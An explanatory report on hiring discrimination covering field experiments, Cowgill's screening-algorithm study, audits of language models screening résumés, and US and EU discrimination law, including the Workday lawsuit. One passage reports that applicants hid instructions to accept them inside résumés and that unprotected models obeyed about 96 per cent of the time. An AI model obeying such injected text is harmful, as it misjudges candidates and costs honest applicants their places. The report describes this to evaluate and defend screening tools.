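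Experiments in different settings consistently show that employers often treat ethnic minorities worse. Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026), in *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, combined 2,928 results from fake applications for jobs and rented homes between 2000 and 2024. Racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15 per cent stronger in hiring than in housing, with a plausible range of 6 to 25 per cent. They suggest that dislike matters more at work because colleagues and customers spend more time together, but this can't be tested with data on replies. According to IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, employers penalise disability, physical unattractiveness and older age at least as heavily as race, though few experiments have covered disability.

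### How small biases add up

In *Bias in Context*, Hardy and colleagues combined recent experiments that varied both the sex and the qualifications of candidates. Being a woman lowered a candidate's rating by 0.30 standard deviations, while better qualifications raised it by 1.61. The penalty for being a woman was therefore a little under a fifth of the reward for being well qualified.

Even a penalty of this size can greatly affect who gets the job. Suppose equal numbers of equally good men and women apply, their ratings follow bell curves, and the women's ratings are on average 0.30 standard deviations lower.

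| Share of all applicants hired | Men hired | Women hired | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 44% | 0.79 |
| 10% | 12.6% | 7.4% | 0.59 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.45 |

The gap between the ratings is the same in every row, but it has a larger effect when the firm hires fewer people, because the proportional difference between two bell curves with slightly different centres is largest at their far ends. The effect would be smaller if the applicants differed widely in real merit.

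Hardy and colleagues ran a large computer simulation that included differences in qualifications and the usual stages of recruitment. In it, seemingly trivial biases produced substantial discrimination and lowered productivity, since some of the men hired were less able than the women who lost out. Very accurate assessments reduced the damage but didn't remove it, and the remaining bias could undo the benefit of recruiting more women to apply. The bias and qualification effects come from experiments, but the estimated losses in hiring and output depend on the simulation's assumptions.

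### A program that overruled the recruiters

To find out whether a firm is choosing the best people, someone has to hire a few it would have rejected. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment that did this at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company had trained a program on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. The program scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged some 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 per cent. Each of these was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to get an interview automatically or to go through a recruiter's usual screening. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

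Recruiters interviewed about half of the flagged applicants without any help from the program. Automatic interviews raised this share by about 30 percentage points, and the extra people were those whom the program liked and the recruiters would have rejected. Nobody can say exactly which individuals these were, but their pass rate follows from the two averages:

pass rate of the extra people = extra job offers ÷ extra interviews

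Cowgill estimates this rate at 37 per cent, so about 30 extra interviews for every 100 flagged applicants led to about 11 extra offers. He reports that the extra interviewees were 14 per cent more likely to pass than applicants chosen by both the program and the recruiters. They accepted about 87 per cent of their offers, and those who joined were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted each day. Lines of code are a crude measure, though the company reviewed all code for quality and didn't pay people by the line.

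The 2020 draft also reports that the program increased the hiring of women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral. But this finding appears only in the introduction, and the section on differences between kinds of candidate is empty. The evidence that the program found good people is therefore much stronger than the evidence about any particular group. If the finding about groups holds, the study would be one of the few to cover both who got hired and how well they did.

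Cowgill warns against judging such a program by the weight it gives each fact about an applicant. A program might mark inexperienced applicants down and still help them, if recruiters had marked them down even more.

### Why inconsistent recruiters can help a program

A program trained on recruiters' decisions can outperform them if they are inconsistent, as Cowgill (2019) explains in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview, one from a type that passes 60 per cent of interviews and the other from a type that passes 40 per cent. The recruiter prefers the weaker type but sometimes picks the stronger one on a whim. The program sees only who got an offer, so it counts everyone the recruiter skipped as a failure. It then always chooses the type with the higher recorded success rate, and outperforms the recruiter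 if that is the stronger type.

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Recorded success, stronger type | Recorded success, weaker type | Interviews passed, recruiter's choices | Interviews passed, program's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 27% | 22% | 49% | 60% |
| 30% | 18% | 28% | 46% | 40% |
| Never | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

When the recruiter picks the stronger type 45 per cent of the time, the records reflect that type's better results, and the program outperforms the recruiter by choosing it every time. At 30 per cent, the program wrongly rates the weaker type as better and does worse than the recruiter, because it removes the whims that used to give the stronger type a chance. The program improves on the recruiter only if the recruiter picks the stronger type more than 40 per cent of the time. If the pass rates were 90 and 10 per cent, that threshold would fall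 to 10 per cent, so a program can more easily correct a prejudice that makes hiring much worse than one that makes it slightly worse.

If interviewers also wrongly failed a third of the stronger type's candidates who should have passed, that type's recorded success rate in the top row would fall from 27 to 18 per cent, and the program would choose the weaker type. Prejudice in grading interviews can therefore cancel the benefit that a program can get from noise in choosing whom to interview.

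When the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the program copies the recruiter's choices exactly, and a developer who checked it against past decisions would find an excellent fit. Cowgill argues that programs fit past decisions less well in the settings where they can do most to reduce bias. An employer who buys the program that best matches its past decisions may therefore get one that repeats its own prejudice.

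### Swapping the names on résumés for language models

Large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant. Researchers can test these models much faster than they can test companies, because a model answers every application. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) followed the design of Kline and colleagues with 14 models and about 6,000 real job advertisements. The study gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

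The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, favoured white names. It accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues say this gap is larger than the one among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points, but it matches the main figure of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues report.

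None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points: GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma-4-31B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B, GLM-5.1, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast. The results for the last two could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The other four, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss-120b, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, had no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, while Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that the racial preference reversed because developers later trained their models against bias, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they can't say how typical its preference for white names was.

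The average gap also doesn't show how often a name changed the decision. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, 3.01 points, but it treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent of all pairs. The gap implies that it accepted only the Black applicant in about 2,180 of these pairs and only the white applicant in about 1,460, so most of the differences cancelled out. The model's bias between groups was modest, but in about one pair in seven, one applicant lost an interview because of a name.

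Gao and colleagues tested no model released after April 2026, and several of the commercial models were the smaller or faster versions in their families. Each model received only the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, without a list of the job's requirements. Such details may affect the results. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Instructions to avoid bias had worked in simple tests, but failed when the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name and a description of its culture.

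### How the form of the question changes the answer

*Beyond the Name* (2026) found that even after names and other identifying fields were removed, the rest of a résumé revealed a lot about an applicant's ethnic background, but it detected no effect on screening. Most models accepted every applicant, which produces a perfect selection-rate ratio even if the model favours one group. When models instead scored applicants out of 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points.

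Asking a model to choose between two résumés can exaggerate a small difference. If it would score one applicant 70.1 and another 70.0, it may pick the first every time, turning a gap of 0.1 points into a 100 per cent preference. Models may also prefer whichever résumé comes first. If an auditor always put group A first and the model chose the first résumé 70 per cent of the time, the audit would show a strong preference for A that didn't exist. Showing every pair in both orders solves this problem. But if an employer uses the model to choose between the last two candidates, even a difference of 0.1 points could decide who gets the job, so it is best for an audit to ask the model the same form of question as the employer does.

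Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They compared six ways of asking the models to assess applicants, including yes-or-no decisions, scores, and rankings of several applicants. Experts in each field had checked which version of a résumé was stronger. This is one of the few audits to measure both whether a model's assessments reflect qualifications and whether it treats groups differently. Scores generally tracked differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did, and the order of presentation affected choices between two résumés. The researchers changed the names on the résumés to suggest different races, ethnicities and Indian castes, and found little or no bias in any of the models.

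Both parts of that result matter, because a model that gave every applicant a score of 50 would show no bias over names but would also be useless. A recruiter who wants to know whether a tool is fair should first check whether it can tell a good applicant from a bad one.

Roy and colleagues also found that applicants could cheat by putting hidden or open instructions to accept them in their résumés. The least protected models followed these instructions in about 96 per cent of cases. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions cut this to below 6 per cent. Without such protection, the model misjudges applicants who cheat and may unfairly give them places that would have gone to honest applicants.

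### The same candidate, differently presented

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested accuracy without comparing groups. They created applicants at known levels of competence and wrote several résumés for each, changing the wording, structure and polish but not the evidence of competence. A model that judged only competence would make the same choice between two applicants whichever versions of their résumés it read.

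Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the open models tested at identifying stronger applicants, with a validity of 0.781. But it reversed its choice in 29.6 per cent of matched comparisons when only the presentation changed. Mistral-7B had a validity of 0.644 and reversed its choice in 41.4 per cent of comparisons. These are small models, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

This is the erratic recruiter's flaw, and it helps explain the results of the name experiment, where Llama-3.1-8B also changed its decisions more often than any other later model. Some of its sensitivity to names may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Its decisions can be unstable for everyone and still slightly favour one group, so an auditor also needs to vary irrelevant details other than names to know how much of the effect is due to race.

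A tool's seemingly random errors can also produce a difference between groups. If applicants from one group more often pay for professional help with their résumés, a model that rewards polish will favour that group. In an audit that ignored groups, the effect of polish would look like random variation.

### When a person has the last word

Employers often say a tool only advises and a recruiter decides. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this arrangement with 528 people who screened résumés alongside simulated AI recommendations. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the applicants were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how racially biased the recommendations were. Biased recommendations changed people's decisions.

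The company Cowgill studied also tested how far recruiters follow a program. Recruiters who judged the flagged applicants independently agreed with the program about 60 per cent of the time, leaving out applicants who withdrew. When they knew the program had recommended an interview, they agreed 85 per cent of the time, although nobody had told them how well it performed. Cowgill found that the recruiters' own ratings added nothing to the program's predictions, so deferring to it was probably sensible in that company. But deferring to a biased program would spread its errors. An employer therefore can't treat a recruiter's approval as independent evidence that a recommendation was fair or correct, and an audit of the tool alone doesn't show how the firm hires.

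### What an audit should include

Psychologists Richard Landers of the University of Minnesota and Tara Behrend of Purdue University have proposed a broader kind of audit for AI systems that make predictions about people. Erdman (2022), in *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, describes their guidelines, which draw on a century of work on psychological and educational testing. The guidelines start from three views of fairness and bias: how individuals judge whether a decision was fair, what law and morality require, and how technical fields such as statistics define the terms.

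The audit has 12 components in three categories. The first covers how developers created the system, how it processes information and what it predicts. The second covers how an organisation uses the system, whom its decisions affect and why. The third covers the cultural setting, respect for the people affected, and whether sound research supports the seller's claims. Landers and Behrend want developers to carry out these checks while building a system, and independent auditors to repeat them afterwards.

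Many audits are much narrower. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, criticise those that begin after an organisation has chosen what its system should predict. Their main example is a program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted the cost of future treatment because cost was easy to measure. But hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

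The program worked as designed, so an auditor who compared its predictions with later costs could have approved it. The hiring program that predicted sales from unequal territories would pass the same kind of check.

Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains, who bears the errors, and who can challenge a decision. They expect the objection that auditors shouldn't make policy, and reply that choosing a target is already a policy decision, which an auditor can make visible without taking it over. Landers and Behrend's framework already includes the purpose of a system, so the criticism applies mainly to audits that check only error rates or selection rates. But Ragnedda and Ruiu also want applicants and workers to have some power to change that purpose, which examining it doesn't give them.

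The table lists the evidence an employer would need for each question, and what that evidence would still leave open.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Do we treat equally qualified people differently because of their group? | Matched fake applications for recruiters, or identical résumés with different names for a tool | Whether we choose the best people |
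| Do our scores predict who will do the job well? | A validation study with a sound measure of performance | Whether we use the scores fairly |
| Do our scores underrate one group's later performance? | A comparison of the groups' regression lines | Whether supervisors rate the groups fairly |
| Do we hire some groups at lower rates? | A selection-rate audit | Why the rates differ |
| Would the same person get the same result on another day? | Repeated assessments of the same evidence, with different wording, order or recruiters | Whether the consistent result is correct |
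| Does a tool find better people than our recruiters? | A randomised field experiment like Cowgill's | Whether it would work for other jobs |
| Do we reject people who would have done well? | A trial for a random sample of those we would reject | Whether rejecting them was unfair |
| Do our recruiters correct a tool's bias? | An experiment in which recruiters see recommendations with a known bias | How they behave when nobody is watching |
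| Does a gap come from dislike or from false beliefs? | Recruiters' stated beliefs, checked against the facts, and their decisions after they learn the facts | Whether acting on a true belief is fair |
| Is our tool predicting the right thing? | A review of the target before anyone builds the tool, including the views of those it will affect | Whose view should prevail if they disagree |

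## Does the law forbid prejudice, inaccuracy or unequal results?

Discrimination law in the United States has two main tests. Disparate treatment concerns the reason for a decision, such as whether a firm rejected an applicant because of her race. Disparate impact concerns the results of a rule that mentions no group, such as a hiring exam that few members of one group pass. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is job-related, which depends largely on its accuracy.

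### Reasons

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to turn people down "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws add disability and, for people aged 40 or over, age. The phrase "because of" covers more than prejudice. An employer who has nothing against group B but rejects its members to please his customers still rejects them because of their group.

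They also cover decisions based on a true average. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made women pay about 15 per cent more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average. Nobody disputed the average, but the Supreme Court ruled against the department because Title VII protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man. If groups A and B were races, Ruth's recruiter couldn't defend rejecting her by proving that only 40 per cent of her group could do the job.

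A mistake about an applicant isn't disparate treatment. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer isn't liable merely because a court thinks it "misjudged the qualifications of the applicants". The mistake can still be evidence of discrimination. If a manager says he hired the best engineer, but the records show that she was plainly the worst applicant, a jury may infer that he is hiding his real reason.

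### Results

The Supreme Court established the second test in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the case about the unnecessary high-school diploma requirement. Before Title VII, the company had confined Black workers at its plant in North Carolina to the lowest-paid department. It required a diploma for the other departments, and on the day Title VII took effect it added two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the requirement continued to do their jobs well.

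The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a requirement that excludes Black applicants is unlawful, whatever the employer intended, unless the employer can show that it relates to job performance.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's page *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. An applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying another practice that would meet the employer's needs with a less unequal effect, but which the employer refuses to adopt.

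| | The practice predicts job performance | The practice doesn't predict job performance |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar selection rates** | Lawful | Usually lawful |
| **Very different selection rates** | Lawful, unless the employer refuses a suitable alternative with a less unequal effect | Unlawful |

A method that is only inaccurate therefore usually breaks no discrimination law. The harsh and erratic recruiters both had a selection-rate ratio of 1.00, and neither considered anyone's group. If a firm chose its engineers by their handwriting and the results didn't differ by group, the people it misjudged would usually have no discrimination claim. Disability law is a partial exception, because an employer has to make reasonable accommodation for an individual applicant, such as a large-print test, whatever the results for disabled people as a group.

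### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, and three other federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The *Guidelines* explain when a difference in results counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and what evidence of validity an employer then needs. They encourage all employers to use valid methods, but don't require a validation study when there is no adverse impact.

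Their rule of thumb divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a firm hires 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, the ratio is 45% ÷ 60%, or 0.75. This is below four fifths, so the agencies would generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. If the firm had hired 48 from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, and the agencies generally wouldn't treat it as such evidence.

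The *Guidelines* allow exceptions because the ratio ignores the number of applicants. The last column below shows how often a gap at least this large would appear by chance if the firm treated the two groups alike.

| Applicants from each group | Hired from A | Hired from B | Ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | About two in three |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | About one in 25 |
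| 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 0.83 | Less than one in 100,000 |

The smallest firm fails the four-fifths rule even though its gap may well be due to chance, while the largest passes even though its gap almost certainly isn't. Under the *Guidelines*, agencies can count a smaller difference as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and can disregard a larger one based on very few people.

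Passing the four-fifths rule is no defence to a claim of disparate treatment. In the fake-application experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, the ratio of Black to white reply rates was 0.92 overall and about 0.81 at the companies with the worst grade. Both ratios pass the rule, yet the applicants' names appear to be the reason for the gap.

### Executive Order 14281

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an order that aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by a coalition of civil rights groups, the order also pushes agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions won on this basis. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order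 Targets Disparate Impact Liability* adds that the attorney general has to consider whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact.

A president can't repeal a statute by order, so applicants can still sue under Title VII. The order has mainly changed what the government does. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). It now treats school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discrimination only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission made a retreat the following month (Appel, *FTC pares back disparate impact*, 2026).

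The EEOC moved more slowly because it lacked a quorum for much of 2025, after Trump removed two Democratic commissioners. *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* (Today's General Counsel) describes how the commission began to withdraw older rules after a second Republican appointee restored the quorum. In October 2026 the commission voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, which *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) describes as best practices for employers. A ban on applicants with criminal records is a typical subject for a disparate-impact claim because it can exclude some racial groups more than others without mentioning race.

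In December the EEOC voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that companies report their workers' race and sex. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, notes that the commission had used the reports to look for signs of discrimination. The reports cover a company's workforce but not its applicants, so officials could not calculate selection rates from them, though they could use them to decide where to investigate.

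The *Uniform Guidelines* are on the same list. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to withdraw them had gone to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The EEOC explains in its regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The *Guidelines* are therefore an interpretation, and withdrawing them would not change the 1991 statute. Employers would still have to show that a test with unequal results is job-related, but they would no longer have the government's guidance on how to show it.

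### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of how these rules apply to hiring software. Workday sells recruitment software to large employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

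Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the case in San Francisco, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the claim of disparate impact proceed. Although Workday is not the employer, Lin accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed over to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*. The EEOC originally backed Mobley on this point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), but the agency has since deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI.

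Workday denies the claims and says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). This is a better answer to disparate treatment than to disparate impact, because a rule can ignore race and still produce unequal results, as Duke Power's diploma rule did. The plaintiffs also allege that the software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in a work history, and reject people because of them. In June 2026 Lin let that claim proceed under disability law. She also allowed claims under California law from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood of Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

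The largest part of the case concerns age. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a single action. She said they will have to identify a specific practice and prove that it caused a significant disparate impact on a protected group, but she did not list inaccuracy as something they must prove. Accuracy would matter if Workday had to defend the tool, and that defence is easier for age claims than under Title VII because a reasonable factor other than age is enough.

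More than 15,000 people had joined by 10 November 2026, when Workday asked Lin to break up the group and refuse a wider class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contain no ages. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

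That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting platform took more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers, roughly one for every 13 applications. An applicant with a 2 per cent chance at each job has a 45 per cent chance of getting no offers from 40 applications. If a tool halved her chance at each job, that figure would rise to 67 per cent, so 40 rejections would be unremarkable either way. To detect the effect, someone has to know applicants' ages and compare the success rates of thousands of older and younger ones.

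Workday says it rigorously tests its products for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege covers the data because the company's lawyers had curated them, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. An employer or seller that wants to rely on its tests in public may therefore have to give up the privilege.

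In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). A later appeal could still end the largest part of the case, because two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that only existing employees can bring such claims. Lin has set a hearing on the class and the collective for 9 March 2027.

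### New York's audit and other local rules

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent audit of automated tools that largely determine hiring decisions at least once a year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

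A comparison at the median can miss differences at the top. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of groups A and B, and 50 in each group are above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are from group A, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

Pooling jobs can hide differences too. If a tool selects 60 of 100 people from group A and 30 of 100 from group B for one job, and the reverse for another, the combined ratio is again 1.00, although the tool selected one group at twice the rate of the other for each job. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Stanford researchers found tools can pass an aggregate audit and still systematically screen out particular groups.

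The audit doesn't cover age or disability, so it wouldn't have produced the figures that the Workday plaintiffs lack. It doesn't cover accuracy either, and a tool that gave everyone a random score would have ratios close to 1.00. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, but *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement.

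State laws differ over whether unequal results are enough to make the use of AI unlawful. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the *effect* of discriminating against protected groups, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. A Texas law that took effect the same month forbids people to develop or use AI with the *intent* to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent. A program that learned to reject more applicants from group B, though nobody intended it to, could therefore break Illinois law but not the Texas AI law. In Connecticut, since 1 October 2026, employers can't use AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

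### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

European Union directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected ground such as race, sex or age. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means to it.

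In EU law, as in America, direct discrimination doesn't require hostility. In the *Feryn* case (2008), the director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors said publicly that he couldn't employ immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the statement was itself direct discrimination, although no rejected applicant had complained. Accuracy isn't a general defence. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics showed different risks. Age is the main exception, because member states may allow direct age discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

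Indirect discrimination has no four-fifths rule, and claimants don't always need statistics, because the definition includes rules that *would* put a group at a disadvantage. The employer also has more to prove than in America, where an applicant who accepts that a test is job-related has to identify a suitable alternative herself. In Europe, an employer whose test is challenged has to show that it is necessary, and so must be ready to explain why a less harmful method wouldn't do.

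None of this helps someone whom a tool misjudged for reasons unrelated to any group. The EU's AI Act (2024) also regulates accuracy. It treats AI systems that employers use to filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Companies that sell these systems must check their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and the systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". Sellers must state that level in the instructions, and employers must assign competent people to oversee the system. An erratic tool could therefore break the Act even if its errors fell equally on every group. However, the Act gives no figure for an appropriate level, so much depends on technical standards.

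As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring systems, to December 2027 at the latest, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then supported a fixed date of 2 December 2027. In the meantime, the directives on discrimination apply to hiring software, as does the Act's ban on most systems that infer people's emotions at work. The ban has been in force since February 2025, and the EU adopted it partly because such systems are unreliable.

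| Rule | Are reasons decisive? | Do unequal results matter? | Does accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Yes | As evidence of the reason | Only as evidence of the reason |
| US disparate impact | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the employer's defence |
| New York's audit law | No | Employers must measure and publish them | No |
| EU direct discrimination | Yes, but motive is irrelevant | As evidence | Rarely |
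| EU indirect discrimination | No | Yes | Yes, as part of the justification |
| EU AI Act | No | Sellers must look for bias in their data | Yes, for everyone |

### Should employers be liable for unequal results?

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it makes employers treat people by race to avoid unequal results. Trump's order says that it leads businesses to "engage in racial balancing" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination*, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that this violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment. The National Association of Scholars' *Trump Administration Ends Federal Disparate-Impact Theory Use* also supports the order.

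*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned an exam that New Haven gave its firefighters for promotion to captain. The pass rate was 64 per cent for white candidates and 37.5 per cent for both Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. Fearing a disparate-impact claim, the city threw out the results. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed, because the city had no strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused a better alternative. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

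The White House describes the theory as treating differences in outcomes as a sign of unlawful discrimination, which leaves out the employer's defence, one New Haven could have relied on. But the defence costs money, and a firm that can't afford a validation study may drop a useful test for fear of a lawsuit and go back to interviews that predict less accurately.

Supporters include the Leadership Conference, which argues that the order misunderstands the law, and the charitable arm of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, which has defended job applicants' disparate-impact claims in the Workday case. One of their arguments comes from Griggs, where the Supreme Court reasoned that neutral requirements can preserve the effects of earlier discrimination. Schools in North Carolina had long given Black pupils a worse education, so the diploma rule continued to exclude the people Duke Power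 had excluded by race.

Another argument for disparate-impact law is that an employer's reasons are hard to prove. Employers seldom write down a bad reason, and the economists' work on taste and belief shows that dislike, mistaken beliefs and accurate beliefs can all produce the same gap. The law lets an applicant challenge a requirement without proving which of these lies behind it. It can also make hiring more accurate, since an employer that has to justify a requirement may find that it needlessly excludes capable people.

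Both sides should be able to agree about many cases once there is evidence. A test that clearly predicts performance is usually lawful, and an employer has little reason to keep one that doesn't. They disagree about who should bear the consequences when nobody knows whether a test works. Disparate-impact law puts them on the employer, who chose the test and holds the records. Without that law, they would fall on the applicants the test excludes.

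## Which remedies reduce prejudice, and which reduce error?

An employer who wants to avoid both lawsuits and bad hires has to know what is going wrong before choosing a remedy. Accurate figures can correct a false belief about a group, but not a dislike of it. A recruiter whose judgements are inconsistent needs better evidence about candidates, or colleagues whose errors offset hers.

### Two routes to less discrimination

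The psychologists Axt and Lai argue in *Reducing Discrimination* that discrimination depends on how many errors assessors make and on how much those errors favour one group over another. An employer can therefore reduce it by making fewer errors or by making them less one-sided. In their example, 50 men and 50 women apply to a technology company for 50 internships, and half of each sex are qualified. The company judges 60 per cent of the applicants correctly. In three quarters of its errors about men, it hires an unqualified man, and in three quarters of its errors about women, it rejects a qualified woman.

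| | Wrong decisions | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Accuracy rises to 92%, and the errors stay as lopsided | 8 | 27 | 23 |
| Accuracy stays at 60%, but only 55% of errors about men favour them, against 45% for women | 40 | 27 | 23 |

The printed tables contain 20 qualified men and 30 qualified women, which contradicts the description, so the starting figures are 30 men and 20 women. With either set of figures, each remedy closes 80 per cent of the gap. An auditor who counted only men and women would find the two remedies equally good, but the first also prevents 32 wrong decisions.

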